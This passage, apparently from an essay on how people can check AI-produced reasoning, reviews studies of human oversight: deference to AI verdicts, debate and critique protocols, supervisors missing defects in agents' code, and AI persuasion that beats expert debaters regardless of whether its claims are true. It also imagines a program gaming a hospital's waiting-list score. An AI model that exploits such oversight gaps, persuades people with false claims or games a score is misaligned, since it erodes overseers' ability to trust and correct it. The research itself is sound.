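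Much depends on which elements of the process are relevant to justifying the answer. If someone found the numbers 83 and 97 in a dream, the dream is irrelevant, because multiplying them justifies the answer without it. A simulation's forecast often has no such independent support, so the steps that produced it matter a great deal.

Crooked Timber (2026) points out that people, too, have no access to many of their own brain processes, though they can track what goes in and what comes out. A Go professional who can't explain why a shape is good relies on a process like this, and other players trust the judgement because of the professional's record. But a record is good evidence only about cases like those it contains, as KataGo's trouble with rings showed.

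*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) argues that opacity does little harm when a network only suggests an idea that people then justify in some other way. In one example, mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometry and an algebraic quantity called its signature, so they trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, which suggested that the link existed. They then identified the three measurements that affected the predictions most and used them to form a conjecture. After constructing counterexamples, they revised the conjecture and proved the new version, in a proof that doesn't mention the network.

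His other example is predicting where aftershocks strike. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that didn't, a network assigned the higher risk to the right place about 85% of the time, compared with 58% for the best existing theory. The researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities. Three quantities that geophysicists had not considered relevant explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. A theory that uses them can be justified by its own physics and predictions. Duede contrasts both cases with protein folding, where the network's output is itself the finding.

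His argument is convincing when people have some other way to justify the idea, as they do for the knots and the unit distance counterexample. But it leaves out ideas that the network never suggests. If an opaque system steers researchers away from a promising quantity, no later proof will reveal the omission.

In both examples, people also learned something because they found out which quantities mattered. Duede considers a related objection, that identifying the important measurements of a knot amounts to interpreting the network. He replies that the inputs were never hidden, and that the mathematicians could have found the important ones by trying combinations. That is a good answer about justification, but to learn what they did, the mathematicians needed to know which three measurements mattered as well as that a link existed.

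### What a score, a proof and a judgement can catch

Suppose a hospital asks for a plan to shorten its waiting list, and a program proposes removing every patient who misses a phone call. The plan scores well because the list gets shorter. A formal proof might even show that no other plan shortens the list as cheaply. A person would still have to point out that the hospital wanted to shorten the list by treating patients.

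Scores are a good way to find out whether an answer works, however right or wrong it looks. They don't reveal weaknesses that the test conditions don't bring out, or show which part of an answer made it work. They also don't reveal that a question was badly stated, because the score keeps rising as the program gets better at the wrong task.

A formal proof covers every case its statement applies to, including cases that nobody would think to test. Formal proofs are especially useful when machines produce more than people can read. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines an AI that writes 100 papers a day, of which 99 are correct. A mathematician would have to check all 100 to find the incorrect one, might still miss it, and couldn't safely build on the others in the meantime. The paper argues that ten papers a year with formal proofs would be worth more.

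When a question is badly stated, a proof checker certifies the answer to a different question. Klowden and Tao (2026) point out in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that an AI given a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros could formally prove the theorem false. Mathematicians would notice the error at once because they know what to expect of that theorem, but they might miss a similar one in a statement that is new to them.

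Klowden and Tao also describe an informal check that mathematicians have long used, the "smell" of a proof. Before going through the lines, an experienced reader looks for a clear strategy, an explanation of why the result holds, and the part that overcomes the main difficulty. This was a useful guide because authors who lacked good intuition usually wrote proofs that showed it. With AI, style can stop being evidence about the mathematics, because an AI can write a polished argument that contains an elementary mistake, or an "odorless" proof that is correct but gives little insight.

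Checking by familiarity can also reject good work. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) used an AI judge to compare AI-written proofs with human ones, and the judge flagged 29 as wrong. Two experts reviewed all 29 and found three correct. The judge had compared those three with a longer human proof that deals separately with cubes, and had treated the missing case as an error. It didn't reject everything unfamiliar, since it classed 371 proofs as taking a genuinely different route from the human one.

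People make the same mistake, and in policy, ethics and much of science they have little besides judgement to rely on. A policy's effects may take years to appear, and by then other causes have affected them too. In ethics, people disagree about what a good result would be. Still, judgement is the only one of these checks that lets someone reject the question itself, provided they know what the question was for. People may also accept a question they should reject. For decades, most people who worked on Erdős's unit distance conjecture asked how to prove it rather than whether it was true.

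### How different a reasoner could be

Some philosophers doubt that reasoning could be completely alien to people. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) criticises the claim that different people, or different eras of science, might think in systems of concepts that can't be translated into one another. He criticises Feyerabend, among others, who called some rival theories "incommensurable".

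Davidson argues that a wholly alien system of concepts would have to be largely true but untranslatable. But people understand what it means for a foreign sentence to be true only by translating it. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of the German.

Davidson thinks that partial differences raise a similar problem. Suppose a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch, a kind of two-masted boat, and admires the "yawl", which is another kind. The friend has probably seen the boat clearly but uses the word differently. A listener who concludes this has to assume that the friend is right about most things. Disagreement makes sense only against a large background of agreement, so "we could not be in a position to judge" that others' concepts were radically different from our own.

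Davidson's argument leaves room for useful machines that people can't follow. Nobody has to translate AlphaZero's play into beliefs to see that it wins, so a score can show that a process works even if no one could recognise it as thought. But the argument makes it doubtful that such a machine could show people which of their beliefs was false, because they would need enough in common with it to state the disagreement.

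The unit distance proof is consistent with this. Number theorists could say what it did differently because it used concepts they already had.

The philosopher of science Helen Longino is more hopeful about differences in outlook. In her view, background assumptions determine what scientists count as evidence for a theory, and criticism from people with other points of view keeps those assumptions under control. She thinks this works only if a community has places to express criticism, members who respond to it, public standards for assessing theories, and equality of intellectual authority.

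A strange result alone does not count as criticism under these conditions. Go players and KataGo share a public standard, since both play to win under the same rules, but the program can't answer an objection in words. A language model can, though its explanation may not reflect how it found the result. Equality may be the hardest condition to meet, because people won't press an objection if they assume the machine knows better, or listen to the machine if they assume it knows nothing.

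### Experiments with people judging stronger systems

Several experiments have tested whether people can tell when a more capable system is wrong. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after questioning an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. The model's answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all of them. Seeing arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but did not clearly improve accuracy overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

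*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found the same deference on 122 items where an AI had low confidence and human judgement should be most useful. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

The results improve when people judge only the cases that suit them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. People and an AI with a search engine each rated whether the sentences were accurate. The AI was better overall, but people were better on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest:

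| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Several people, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people voting on the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

On the doubtful sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. That accounts for the gain from combining them:

280 × (71.3% − 60.5%) / 1,918 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

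People's accuracy depended heavily on what the AI showed them. Its verdict and reasoning helped when the verdict was right but made them less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. Search results and quotations from web pages, with no verdict, helped in the cases the AI had got right and did no measurable harm in the others. This is encouraging, because people could use a stronger system's work without relying on its verdict. But once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered it.

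Judging an answer can also be easier than producing one. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) used mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. A small language model got 46.1% right, and people answering on their own did worse. People's accuracy rose to 53.1% when they assessed the model's answers, and to 56.3% when they assessed critiques of those answers. The model was weak, so the method still needs testing with models that are far more capable than the people judging them.

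Another proposal is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tried this on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

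| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser, arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate between two AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped people correct a mistaken belief, and the optimistic argument depends on this. But a single judge was still only modestly more accurate than random guessing, which would be right half the time. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance.

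After a debate, people's confidence was some guide to whether they were right. Of those who were at least 85% confident, 75% had the correct answer, compared with 61% of everyone. Confidence was much less informative in ordinary supervision of AI agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people who oversaw agents' work on code. They ran tests and inspected results, but often didn't run the test that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence hardly varied between tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied a great deal.

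### Being convinced

Feeling convinced is an especially poor check when the machine is good at convincing people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further on average. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus after a conversation. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

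The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect on opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

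Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to help the debaters learn from the machine. Forty-three of them spent eight hours studying their old conversations, practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. Go professionals improved after that kind of study, but the debaters gained only one point, which could be chance. The AI's main advantage was how much it wrote and how fast, which people can't copy. It sent about 294 words in under a second, while a debater needed a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

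The effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That does little to help someone who has to approve or reject a machine's proposal on the day they read its argument.
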